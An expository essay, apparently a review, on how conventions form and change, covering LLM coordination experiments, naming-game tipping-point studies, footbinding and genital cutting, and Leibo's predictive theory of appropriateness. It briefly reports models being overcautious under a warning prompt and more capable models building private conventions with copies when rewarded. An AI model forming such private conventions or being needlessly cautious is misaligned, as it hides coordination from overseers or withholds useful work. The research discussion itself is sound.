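Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, name miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three ways groups of AI agents can fail. They define miscoordination as agents with the same goal doing less well together than they could. This covers both senses of coordination failure, since two agents stuck at 7 in the climbing game are miscoordinating even though their actions match. The paper gives three causes: agents may have learned incompatible strategies, may be unable to tell whose action caused a result, or may have met too rarely to learn about each other.

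To illustrate the problem, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained copies failed in only two. Each trained model followed its own rule, so the experiment mostly shows how well the models had learned their rules. A more capable model trained on a single country's rule might well do the same if it couldn't tell which rule its partner had learned.

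Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. One agent can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, as with Schelling's parachutists. Announcements are less useful when there is no time to make them, or when an agent doesn't realise there is anything to agree on.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning directly. In its Cat & Dog game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light, which loses no points, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which loses 5. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also drop out for a small reward. The light earns the pair 10 points if they have agreed on a code, but otherwise the best choice is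 to remove the wall, which guarantees a net 5.

Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that "there is no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but still used the light, with "on" meaning cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning of "on" was dog. Some agents put the options in alphabetical order, with cat before dog, but that order depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

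Hayler and colleagues then told the models that they were playing with an identical copy. A model with a consistent idea of the natural code could have used it and earned 10. But GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 percent of the time to about 5 percent. It turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal it was.

Other games had two competing focal points. In one, a lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and a different lever had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Either choice would have been sensible if the partner had made it too.

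Copies of one model can still have an advantage when they communicate in words. In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), isolated copies of seven models played a signalling game with 300 pairs of words. Copies of the same model could often coordinate, and pairs of different models did consistently worse. Associations between words probably give copies more in common than an arbitrary choice between "on" and "off" does.

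As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues added a short instruction to the prompt that warned models against relying on arbitrary conventions. With it, the models consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog. But the instruction can make models too cautious. In games where partners had time to establish a convention as they played, they kept to the safe option instead. The remedy also depends on independent developers agreeing to use it.

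### Performance in late 2026

Newer models do much better when they can write and test a program. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that would play well with independently written partners. Each model had two hours to test and revise its program, and could not see the programs from other runs. Hayler and colleagues had tested older models, which wrote their programs in one attempt.

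On all six standard layouts of Overcooked V2, a game about sharing a kitchen, the new programs beat every earlier method that Chirra and colleagues compared. On one layout, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 with their training partners and −81 with agents from other runs, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172 respectively. In a version of Yokai with imperfect memory, Claude's programs averaged 6.9 when paired across runs, and pairs of people in a small sample averaged 5.7. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together.

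The Hanabi results separate two abilities that earlier tests had mostly treated as one. Many human players follow a published set of conventions about what hints mean, and so does a program called the Will-Hanabi bot. The table compares how well agents play with others produced by the same method and how well they play with the bot:

| Player | With a separate run of the same method | With the bot that follows human conventions |
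|---|---|---|
| Self-play with strong random exploration | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.76 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules of the game only | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions described in text | 20.80 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.14 | 21.97 |

The agents that played almost perfectly with each other were nearly useless to a partner with human habits. When given a written description of the conventions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored close to the 21.05 points that the bot earns with a copy of itself. The neural network in the last row trained by self-play, but it was also rewarded for agreeing with a program written from the same description.

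The same options may stand out to models trained on much the same text, and that text may have included descriptions of the games. But memory of the games can't fully explain the models' coordination, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchen layouts, and the programs also worked together on two layouts that Chirra and colleagues had newly designed.

These results support Hammond and colleagues' expectation that more capable systems will miscoordinate less. But when Chirra and colleagues asked models for programs that would score highest with a copy of themselves, more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners. More capable models are also better at building private conventions when developers reward this.

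### Newcomers and reformers

An agent that joins a group has to learn what the others do and do the same, while an agent trying to change the group's convention has to keep acting differently even though it earns less by doing so. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe five agents who each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If one always chooses A while the other four choose B, it earns nothing and the others have no reason to switch.

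With a single partner, persistence can work. If A always chose action 1 in the climbing game, B's three actions would earn 11, −30 and 0, and B would soon learn to choose action 1 too. Ordinary learners don't persist like this because they also learn from the −30s to avoid action 1.

Experiments with unfamiliar partners have mostly tested newcomers. The nine drivers in the traffic game had stopped learning before the tenth arrived, and the Will-Hanabi bot never learns, so a deviator could not have changed their conventions.

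A newcomer can, however, join a convention that is better than any it would have found by itself. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of the stag hunt, two agents gather plants for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Pairs trained by self-play never learned to hunt. An agent often did learn if it had observed hunters, and with a hunting partner it scored more than the self-trained pairs. To produce the first hunters, the researchers had to change the rewards so that plants were worth nothing and hunting without a partner was worth a little.

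## 2015–2021: Committed minorities among people

A fair test of whether persistent deviators can change a convention needs a group whose members are still learning, and deviators who keep using the alternative whatever the others do. Researchers call these deviators a committed minority. In 2018 social scientists planted committed minorities among people playing the naming game. Players meet in random pairs, each chooses a name for the same thing, and they earn a reward if the names match.

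### How a name catches on

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited players online and showed everyone in a group the same photograph of a face. In each round, players were paired, and both typed a name for the face without seeing the other's entry. If the names matched, each player gained $0.50. If not, each lost $0.25, though nobody's balance could fall below zero. The partners then saw each other's choice and moved on to new partners. Players didn't know how large the group was, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

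In groups of 24 where any two players could meet, more than 60 percent of players were using the same name by round 12, and all were by round 22. Groups of 48 and a group of 96 also agreed on a single name in about the same number of rounds.

Groups in which each player had only four possible partners never settled on a single name. Pairs began to match sooner, in some cases half the time by round 4, but after 25 rounds they still matched less than 75 percent of the time, and only about a third of the players used the most popular name. Neighbours had settled on local names and then had little reason to give them up. In Ellison's and Young's models, local contacts help a new practice spread, but the new practice in those models has an advantage, whereas every name in this experiment was equally good.

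Focal points don't seem to explain the agreement. Players in every group tried more names than there were players, and the results were the same when players had to pick from ten names listed in random order. In a survey afterwards, everyone in the fully mixed groups could say which name was most popular, but nobody knew how many people were using it, so what they knew was well short of common knowledge in Lewis's sense.

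### The 2018 experiment

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, used the same game to see what it takes to overturn a name. They recruited 194 people for ten groups of 20 to 30 members, some of whom were the experimenters' confederates. Each player earned 10 cents for a match and lost 10 cents for a mismatch.

The groups first played until all but at most two players used the same name. The confederates usually typed nothing during this phase, though in two of the five trials they all used one name to speed up agreement. The confederates then switched together to a new name, such as "Mary", and kept to it until the end. The experimenters chose new names that had caught on in earlier studies, so that they would be as natural as the established ones. Players couldn't tell who was a confederate, or whether they had met a partner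 before.

Each trial compared two groups of the same size, one with a minority below 25 percent and one with a minority of 25 percent or more.

| Confederates' share of the group | Other players using the new name at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 25% (21% at most) | 6% on average |
| 25–27% | 72–100% |
| 31% | Everyone |

In the five groups with smaller minorities, a few players tried the new name and then went back to the old one. In all five groups with larger minorities, most players adopted the new name. In one trial, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome. In a group of 24, for example, a sixth confederate raises the minority from 21 to 25 percent.

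The experiment locates the threshold only roughly, because it had just ten groups and none had a minority between 21 and 25 percent. It does show that confederates who lost money by deviating, and didn't mind losing it, could change what the other players did without persuasion, authority or a better name to offer.

### Why a quarter can be enough

Since both names paid the same, a player who knew everyone's choices would switch only if more than half of the others had switched. In Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, the researchers say that standard economic theory would likewise require 51 percent of a group to start the change. A minority can succeed because players judge from a few recent encounters, which sometimes misrepresent the whole group.

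Centola and colleagues model this with a rule close to Young's. Each agent remembers the last 12 names it has heard and uses the most common one. This rule correctly predicted about 80 percent of people's choices in the experiment.

Suppose a quarter of a large population is committed to the new name and everyone else uses the old one. Each name an agent hears has a one in four chance of being the new one. The chance that at least seven of the last 12 were new is 1.4 percent, and the chance of a six–six tie is 4.0 percent. If half of the ties go to the new name, about 3.4 percent of the uncommitted agents will use it. They add to what the others hear, so the new name now comes up 27.6 percent of the time. This raises the share of uncommitted agents who use it to 5.4 percent, then 6.8, then 7.9, and so on until all of them use it.

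With a minority of 21 percent, the same process starts at 1.5 percent and stops at about 2.2 percent. The dividing line is a minority of 24.2 percent, the same figure Centola and colleagues got from simulating large populations.

The threshold depends heavily on memory. Agents who remember only four names are easy to mislead, and a minority of slightly more than 10 percent is enough to convert them. With a memory of 100 names, misleading samples are much rarer and the threshold rises to 40 percent. The threshold falls below 10 percent if the new name pays twice as much as the old one. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25 percent to be universal.

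### The earlier figure of 10 percent

Before the experiment, the best-known theoretical figure was about 10 percent, from Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*. Their agents also meet in random pairs, but an agent can hold both names at once. In each meeting:

1. The speaker says one of the names it holds, chosen at random.
2. If the listener doesn't hold that name, it adds it to its list.
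3. If the listener already holds it, both agents drop the other name.

An agent that knows only the old name switches to the new one after hearing it twice in a row. If 10 percent of the population always says the new name and the rest always say the old one, this happens in one out of 100 pairs of hearings. By comparison, the chance that at least seven out of 12 names heard are new is about one in 20,000. Agents that know both names also say the new one half the time, which helps it spread.

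Centola and colleagues write that their model differs from Xie and colleagues' only in how uncommitted agents decide. The gap between 10 and 24 percent thus comes from one assumption about how much evidence a person needs before changing. Xie and colleagues think their rule suits situations where changing has little downside or where people change without deliberating. Players who lost 10 cents for every mismatch had reason to be more careful, and their results fit the higher figure.

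Other changes to the rules can raise or lower the threshold. It falls to about 7 percent in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), where only the listener revises its list after a meeting. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds from 10 to 40 percent when some agents are more committed than others.

In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), a single committed agent converted all the others in one simulation, which used a real social network of 327 people. Agents in the model meet in groups as well as pairs, and often fail to settle on a name even when everyone present knows it. The agents around the committed one began to hold both names, passed the new one on, and eventually dropped the old one. This depended on the agents' difficulty in agreeing, since groups that agree easily keep returning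 to the name most of them already use.

All these thresholds concern how long a change takes. In Xie and colleagues' model, the committed minority always wins eventually if the population is finite, because its members never change and everyone else can. The time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the population above the threshold, but exponentially below it, so a large population with a minority below the threshold keeps the old name for any practical length of time. If committed agents can also move around a network, the change may take less time. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, found that such minorities nearly always won in their simulations, given enough time.

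### When nobody wants to go first

The confederates had instructions to deviate, but in most groups someone has to volunteer. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler studied whether anyone would. They put 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, students met random partners and chose blue or green. Blue paid everyone more at first. Then one student after another began to earn more from green, until green was better for all of them, and everyone knew this was happening. Students whose colours didn't match paid a penalty, which was larger for those who had chosen the less popular colour.

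Let *b* be the extra gain from green and *m* the largest possible penalty. For a student who prefers green and thinks only about the current round, switching pays when the share of others on green is above

0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*m*.

In the baseline groups, *b*/*m* was 0.14 and the break-even share was 43 percent. If a student expects her own switch to bring the change forward by γ rounds, *b*/*m* is multiplied by 1 + γ, which lowers her threshold. To go first in the baseline, she must expect to speed up the change by more than six rounds. Andreoni and colleagues estimate from the data that about one student in 100 is that optimistic. When a larger gain from green lowers the break-even share to 30 percent, an expected speed-up of 1.5 rounds is enough, and more than half of the students expect at least that.

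Their model predicts that groups will nearly always change if the break-even share is below 35 percent, and seldom if it is much higher. This figure isn't comparable to Centola's 25 percent, which is the share of people who must never give up on the change, because it describes the payoffs that make people willing to start.

| Condition (six groups each) | Break-even share | Groups that changed to green |
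|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Students set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for those who led the change | 43% | 3 |
| Information about what most people preferred | 43% | 4 |
| Opinion poll | 43% | 5 |

The model was right about 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. (For the last two rows, the researchers' later summary, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, counts ten successes instead of nine.)

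The groups that set their own penalties could have made change easier by keeping them low, but they set them high. Students who still preferred blue chose high penalties early on. Later, many who preferred green did the same, apparently to avoid losses during a messy transition. Students who had just paid a large penalty were especially likely to raise it for others. Five of the six groups stayed with a colour that nearly everyone liked less.

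The poll changed no payoffs and showed students only what the others preferred, but that was enough for five of the six groups to abandon the convention. This fits Lewis's view that people will leave a convention once they have good reason to expect others to leave it. Giving students faster information about each other's behaviour didn't help, probably because it mostly showed that everyone else was still choosing blue.

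Even when the change succeeded, most of the students who went first would have earned more if everybody had stayed with blue. They tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more than the others, so a group's chances of changing may depend on having a few such people.

### Private pacts between partners

Players in the naming game can't recognise each other, so every unusual name is evidence about the whole group. In ordinary conversation, however, people know who they are talking to. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, try to explain how two people can change their own usage while the wider population's stays the same.

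Their evidence comes from games in which a speaker repeatedly describes the same abstract figures so that a listener can pick them out. A speaker might begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and after a few rounds say only "martini". People who overhear the short version often can't understand it. In a 1992 experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, a new listener took over after six rounds, and speakers went back to long descriptions before working out new short ones with that listener.

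Hawkins and colleagues propose that people have a general expectation about what a word will mean to anyone in the community, and a separate one for each partner, which starts from the general expectation and adapts quickly. If a friend uses "martini" for a figure, you learn a lot about how your friend uses the word and only a little about how other people do. If several partners independently use it that way, the better explanation is that people in general do, and you begin to use it with strangers.

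An earlier experiment by Fay and others shows this happening. Members of eight-person communities drew pictures to convey ideas to each other, changing partners several times. They started afresh with the first few new partners, but their first drawings with later partners looked more and more like those they had settled on before. The experiment had only four communities, and Hawkins and colleagues ran a larger one to test the pattern.

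This account suggests that a lone deviator has an easier time with people who know him but less influence on the convention. His friends learn his word and use it with him, but keep using the usual one with everybody else. The 25 percent threshold may therefore be too low for groups whose members recognise each other, because they can treat a committed minority as people with odd habits, which participants in the 2018 experiment could not do.

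### Footbinding

For about a thousand years, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet from about age six, which crippled and sometimes killed them. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) argues that this was a convention in Schelling's sense. Families wanted their daughters to marry well, and other families expected a bride with bound feet. A family that stopped on its own would have harmed its daughter's prospects without changing what anyone expected. Some parents thought the practice useless but still felt obliged to follow it.

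The Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665, with severe penalties, but failed. Another edict failed in 1847. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Chinese reformers set up their own society in 1897, and it eventually had 300,000 members.

The second half of the promise matters as much as the first because it guaranteed husbands for the daughters. Pledged families didn't need to be a large share of the population, as long as their children could find partners within the group.

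Footbinding ended quickly once it began to decline. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet was 99 percent in 1889, 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. Mackie takes this speed as a sign that a convention had tipped, since modernisation usually works more slowly.

The speed of the decline and the failure of the early edicts both fit his account. But the reformers also campaigned on the harm that footbinding did and on how foreigners saw it, and the new Nationalist government banned it in 1912. The figures from Tinghsien can't show how much the pledges contributed, because all this happened within a few decades and no comparable district went without pledges.

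Mackie predicted that pledges would also help end female genital cutting in Africa, which he thought the marriage market sustained in the same way. In 1998 he learned that villages in Senegal, beginning with Malicounda, had come up with such a pledge without knowing of his article. According to Mackie, the pledge succeeded in Malicounda, and neighbouring villages then devised their own.

### Genital cutting in Sudan

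By 2015 development agencies were spending millions of dollars a year on programmes that relied on this idea, but nobody had clearly shown that female genital cutting followed the pattern of a coordination game. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested this in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (2015).

In the model of the coordination account, a successful marriage adds *b* to a family's payoff, and cutting a daughter subtracts *c*, which is less than *b*. Families can marry their children to each other only if both cut or neither does. If everyone else cuts, a family that also cuts gets *b* − *c*, and one that doesn't gets nothing. Not cutting is the better choice when the share of families that don't cut exceeds (*b* − *c*)/2*b*. If *c* is half of *b*, that share is one quarter.

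Any mixture of the two practices is unstable in this model, because families on one side of the threshold gain by switching. Communities should therefore have cutting rates close to either zero or 100 percent.

Efferson and colleagues collected data on about 2,300 girls starting school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may not answer truthfully about cutting, so the researchers looked for henna on the girls' feet. Families there apply it when a girl is cut, and at no other time in her early years. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors asked about cutting during the usual medical examination.

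Only one community had a cutting rate of 100 percent. The rates in all the others were spread between 0 and 100 percent, without any gap. A statistical model in which communities vary continuously fitted the data far better than one with two types of community. Families that cut their daughters often lived next door to families that didn't.

The researchers extended their model to allow two separate marriage markets within a single community, one for each practice, as a defender of the coordination account might propose. They still found no stable mixture. They also gave 2,260 adults a test of unconscious associations with cut and uncut girls. Two groups with opposite norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed only one, with most people near the middle.

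This is strong evidence against the simple version of the account, in which all families have the same payoffs and are trapped together. It is weaker evidence against a version in which families differ, because a change can then stop partway, as in Schelling's diagram, and leave a lasting mixture. Efferson and colleagues stress that coordination may matter to some families. In every community they surveyed, some adults said their family would refuse a marriage over cutting, and some said it wouldn't.

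Mackie's case of footbinding in Tinghsien and the case of female genital cutting in Gezira don't directly contradict each other. Footbinding was almost universal and then vanished, as expected of a convention, while cutting was neither universal nor absent. A practice can depend on the marriage market in one place and on religion or ideas about femininity in another.

The difference affects what a committed group of families can achieve. Vogt warns in a University of Zurich news report that a public declaration may only bring together families already inclined to stop, and have little effect on neighbours with private reasons to continue. The Sudanese data don't settle this question because the study didn't test any interventions, as Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar.

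## 2024: The lone deviation as an unlikely completion

Efferson's model of marriage, like most of the models before it, relies on payoffs that the modeller supplies. In December 2024 Joel Leibo and his co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a theory of conventions that doesn't use payoffs. In section 6.2 of *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they turn Millikan's account of copying into a model of actors who behave by predicting what comes next.

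### Acting by prediction

An actor in this model has a memory, which holds text, and a predictive model, which works like a language model. When something happens, the actor retrieves the memories that seem relevant and answers three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the actor is, and what such a person does in such a situation. Leibo's group take these questions from the organisation theorists March and Olsen. The actor acts on its last answer, then adds the episode to its memory, where it can serve as a precedent.

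Nothing in this loop scores how well the action turned out. Leibo's group allow that incentives matter, but treat them as more information for the prediction. An actor that remembers burning its hand, or has only heard that fire burns, is unlikely to predict that it will reach into a fire. Remembering a near miss could keep a driver on the usual side of the road in the same way.

### Which acts count as the same

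Someone who answers the phone with "hi" instead of "hello" is hardly breaking a convention, so the theory needs a test for when two expressions mean much the same. Leibo's group compare what the predictive model expects to follow each of them. Take a text and replace the expression *u* with *v* throughout. Let P₁(*x*) be the probability of a continuation *x* before the swap and P₂(*x*) its probability afterwards. The two expressions have a similar meaning in that context if

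Σ P₁(*x*) ln[P₁(*x*)/P₂(*x*)] < ε,

where the sum runs over all continuations and ε is a small number that the modeller chooses. Mathematicians call the left-hand side the KL divergence. It is zero when the swap changes nothing.

Suppose a caller who hears "hello" returns the greeting 90 percent of the time and does something else 10 percent of the time. Suppose the figures are 88 and 12 percent after "hi", and 10 and 90 percent after "duck duck duck", an odd greeting that Leibo's group uses as an example. The divergence from the responses to "hello" is then 0.002 for "hi" and 1.76 for "duck duck duck". With ε at 0.01, "hi" counts as conforming and "duck duck duck" as a deviation.

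Each expression in a long series may be similar enough to the one before it to pass the test, even though the last would fail against the first. If others follow each small step, usage can drift a long way without anyone having deviated from the usage of the time.

### Editing the past

On Millikan's test, a copy would have been different if its source had been different. Leibo's group turn this into an operation on memory. Suppose that an actor remembers people responding to some situation with the action *a*. An imaginary editor goes through the actor's memory *m* and replaces a fraction *f* of those responses with a different action, *a′*. Call the result R*f*(*m*), so that R₁(*m*) is the memory with every such response replaced. The actor is sensitive to convention in that context if:

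1. Replacing every response makes *a* less likely than before: P(*a* | R₁(*m*)) < P(*a* | *m*).
2. The actor is then more likely to do *a′* than *a*: P(*a′* | R₁(*m*)) > P(*a* | R₁(*m*)).
3. The more responses the editor replaces, the more likely *a′* becomes.

If an editor replaced every "hello" in an actor's memories with "duck duck duck", the actor would begin greeting people with "duck duck duck". The editor would change memories of the actor's own behaviour as well as other people's, because both serve as precedents.

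Leibo's group then ask how much of the past would have to be different. An actor reproduces *a* at a rate *r*, such as 0.9, if P(*a* | *m*) is above *r*. They define the counterfactual weight of precedent, *f*, as the smallest fraction of memories that the editor must replace to raise P(*a′* | R*f*(*m*)) above *r*.

This makes *f* depend on *r* and on how steeply the actor responds to precedent. The definitions require only that the response rises with precedent, so very different actors can count as sensitive to convention. A proportional actor does *a′* exactly as often as *a′* appears in its memory, so 90 percent of its memories must show *a′* before it does *a′* 90 percent of the time. A majority-leaning actor might square the odds. When 75 percent of its memories show *a′* (odds of 3 to 1), it does *a′* 90 percent of the time (odds of 9 to 1), and when 91 percent do, it does *a′* 99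 percent of the time.

The editor can't change everything an actor has learned. People follow some conventions, such as how far apart to stand, without recalling any examples. In the model, this kind of learning is stored in the predictive model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An actor strongly trained to say "hello" might go on saying it after the editor had replaced every memory, and then no *f* would be large enough. Strictly by the definition, that actor isn't sensitive to convention, although its habit came from precedent alone. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, recognise that precedent works through both memory and weights, but their test edits only the memory.

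### Twenty-four actors and one pattern

Counterpart reproduction occurs when several actors act together and each completes its own part of a joint pattern, as a nut completes the pattern that a bolt began. For example, people measure in centimetres because their rulers are marked in centimetres and other people's measurements are in centimetres.

Leibo's group treat a collective as one large actor, whose action is the list of what all its members do. With *n* members, the probability of any such list is the product of the individual probabilities:

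P(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ) = P(*a*₁ | *m*₁) × P(*a*₂ | *m*₂) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *m*ₙ).

Multiplying the members' rates assumes they choose independently, each from its own memory. If every member reproduces its part at rate *r′*, the collective reproduces the whole pattern at a rate of at least *r* as long as *r* < *r′*ⁿ.

Here is what the formula gives for 24 actors:

| Outcome in one round | Each conforms with probability 0.99 | Each conforms with probability 0.95 |
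|---|---|---|
| All 24 conform | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| One named actor deviates and the rest conform | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Exactly one actor deviates, whoever it is | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Two or more deviate | 0.02 | 0.34 |

When each actor conforms 95 percent of the time, a round with exactly one deviator is more common than a round with none. Full conformity is still the most likely single pattern, 19 times as likely as a particular actor deviating alone. At 99 percent conformity, it is 99 times as likely.

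The condition on *r* is very hard to meet in large groups. For 24 actors all to conform in nine rounds out of ten, each must conform with a probability of at least 0.9956. A convention that extends over time lasts only if every step succeeds. If each actor conforms with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all 24 conform ten times in a row is only 0.09. A million drivers who each kept right with a probability of 0.999999 would all do so only 37 percent of the time.

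Leibo's group note that counting similar acts together raises the probabilities. If each of the 24 says exactly "hello" 70 percent of the time and something similar another 29 percent, the chance that all of them say "hello" is about 1 in 5,000, but the chance that all give a similar greeting is 0.79. This doesn't help with driving, where no other act is similar to keeping right. Leibo's group start from Millikan's definition, which doesn't require any particular number of people to conform, but their standard for collectives is stricter than Lewis's. For a large population, the share of members who conform is probably a better measure than the chance that all of them do.

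### An improbable deviation can still succeed

Leibo's group conclude that a lone actor "can only disrupt the current conventions, but won't establish a new one".

The claim about disruption follows because one factor close to zero brings the whole product close to zero. The paper's example is someone who doesn't know how to behave on the London Underground and steps onto the tracks. But the formula treats every deviation as a failure of the entire pattern. If one guest at a party of 24 says "duck duck duck", the other 23 can still greet one another as usual. Whether a deviation disrupts anything in the ordinary sense depends on what the others needed from the deviator.

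The product formula gives the probability of each pattern based on the actors' current memories. It doesn't specify how those memories change after somebody deviates, so it doesn't show that a lone actor can't establish a new convention. In the 2026 version, Leibo and colleagues explain the stability of conventions partly by calling a unilateral deviation a "low-probability completion". That is a reason to expect any one person to deviate rarely, but it doesn't explain why a deviation that does happen would fail.

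A deviation also doesn't have to stay improbable. The confederates in Centola's experiment had instructions to keep typing "Mary". For an actor with such an instruction in its memory, the likely completion is "Mary" rather than the old name.

A lone deviation can be improbable without being ineffective. Showing that it is also ineffective requires the further premise that the deviator's acts make up less than a fraction *f* of the others' relevant memories. Leibo and colleagues (2026) come close to stating this premise when they write that a single agent creates "only a weak new precedent", too weak to shift even that agent's own predictions much. How weak the precedent is depends on how many people see the deviator and how much else they see.

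The premise also has to hold over time, because anyone who copies the deviator adds more precedents. Suppose 24 actors meet in random pairs, and each remembers its own act and its partner's from every round. One of them always does *a′*, and the rest have always done *a*. Each of the others meets the deviator once in 23 rounds, so the deviator's acts make up 1 in 46 of their new memories, or about 2 percent. This is far below *f* for both proportional and majority-leaning actors.

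If the others favour the majority action by squaring the odds, they do *a′* about once in 2,000 rounds. This adds almost nothing to the deviator's share, so the convention persists.

If the others are proportional actors, the lone deviator slowly wins them over. They copy him now and then, others remember the copies, and he never copies them. Suppose each actor remembers 100 rounds, and each new round overwrites a random old one. On average, *a′* fills half of their memories after about 3,200 rounds, and eventually all of them. These actors satisfy all three conditions for sensitivity to convention, so the definitions alone don't rule out unilateral change. The paper's conclusion also depends on people responding less than proportionally to rare precedents. Researchers have since begun to measure how populations of language models respond.

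The length of the actors' memories also matters. In the model as Leibo's group describe it, memory has no size limit. If the proportional actors begin with 100 rounds of *a* and never forget any, *a′* needs about 7 × 10¹⁵ rounds to fill half of their memories. The convention is then safe for any practical length of time, but this is because the actors still remember the earlier rounds of *a*, not because deviating is improbable.

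### Small groups and large audiences

In a small group, a deviator accounts for a larger share of each member's memories. The table shows the same calculation for majority-leaning actors in groups of different sizes, again assuming that old memories fade.

| Members of the group | Deviator's share of another member's new memories, before anyone copies | How often the others end up doing *a′* |
|---|---|---|
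| 2 | 50% | Always |
| 3 | 25% | Always |
| 4 | 17% | 10% of the time |
| 5 | 13% | 3% of the time |
| 24 | 2% | 0.05% of the time |

These are averages, so a run of chance copies in a group of four could still switch the others to the deviator's convention. In a group of three, the deviator succeeds while supplying a quarter of the others' new memories. The others need three quarters to reach a rate of 0.9, and their own early copies supply the rest.

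Leibo's group accept that individuals can change how they and their friends or relatives treat each other. A later section of *A theory of appropriateness* describes friends who develop a bantering style in which insults count as jokes, and an employee and manager who come to an understanding that leaving early on Fridays to pick up a child is fine. One person's betrayal can also ruin a friendship and change what is appropriate between the two afterward.

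These examples conflict with the general claim that individuals can't change conventions, because Leibo's group also say that a convention can exist between just two people. They call the set of people who reproduce a convention its scope. One author's childhood family had a rule that everyone washes their hands on coming home, which is a convention with narrow scope. A convention that a whole society of strangers reproduces has generic scope. The claim is most plausible if it applies only to generic conventions.

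In 2026 Leibo and colleagues wrote, more cautiously, that changing an established convention "generally" takes collective action, and that this is much easier to organise in a family than in society at large. But in a pair, as with Schelling's parachutists, there is little difference between individual and collective action.

Another reason friends are easier to influence is how actors retrieve memories. Before acting, an actor recalls only the memories that best match the present situation. When it meets a friend, these are probably memories of earlier meetings with that friend. The friend's odd habits may then make up nearly all of what the actor recalls, even if they are a tiny part of what it remembers. This fits Hawkins and others' account of private usage between partners.

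A single actor can also fill a large share of many actors' memories if everybody watches him. Suppose that in every round each majority-leaning actor remembers its own act, its partner's act and the act of one public figure. The public figure then supplies a third of all new memories. If he always does *a′*, he converts the whole population, whatever its size.

Leibo's group mention people with this kind of reach but leave them out of the formal argument. Besides their footnote about influential persuaders, they discuss norm entrepreneurs, who break a norm in public to weaken it. Their example is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat to a white passenger on a segregated bus in Alabama in 1955. They add that such attempts often fail. Parks is an awkward example of a lone deviator, since her arrest set off a year-long bus boycott by thousands of people.

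### Disapproval as a precedent

So far the actors have only copied one another. Leibo's group define a norm as behaviour that people support through a generic convention of approving and disapproving, which they call sanctioning. Here a sanction works as information, whereas in many economic models it reduces the deviator's payoff. If a single episode in which someone did *a′* and met with disapproval is added to an actor's memory, that actor becomes less likely to do *a′*.

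The actor need not be the person people criticised. If you tell a friend that the prime minister has behaved badly, the prime minister will probably never hear of it, but your friend learns something about how people expect prime ministers to behave and may repeat it to others.

Disapproval can therefore turn a lone deviation into a precedent for the old practice. Witnesses remember that somebody did *a′*, but if someone objected, they remember the objection too.

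This could be enough to preserve a convention that would otherwise be replaced. In the earlier case of 24 proportional actors, the lone deviator eventually converted everybody. But if one in ten instances of *a′* meets with disapproval, and witnesses remember each of these as an instance of *a*, the new practice levels off at about 16 percent of the others' behaviour instead of taking over. If half of the instances meet with disapproval, it levels off at about 2 percent.

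Sanctioning is a convention in this theory, so each act of disapproval also sets a precedent for disapproving. Leibo's group conjecture that populations with established norms will tend to keep them, and that newcomers will adopt them. They give reasons for both but don't prove either. The same feedback can overturn a norm. When people began to disapprove of smoking in public, their disapproval gave others an example to follow, and smoking there quickly became inappropriate.

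A public deviator faces this feedback on a larger scale. Everyone sees him do *a′* and sees how people react. Whether he weakens or strengthens the norm may depend on which the audience remembers.

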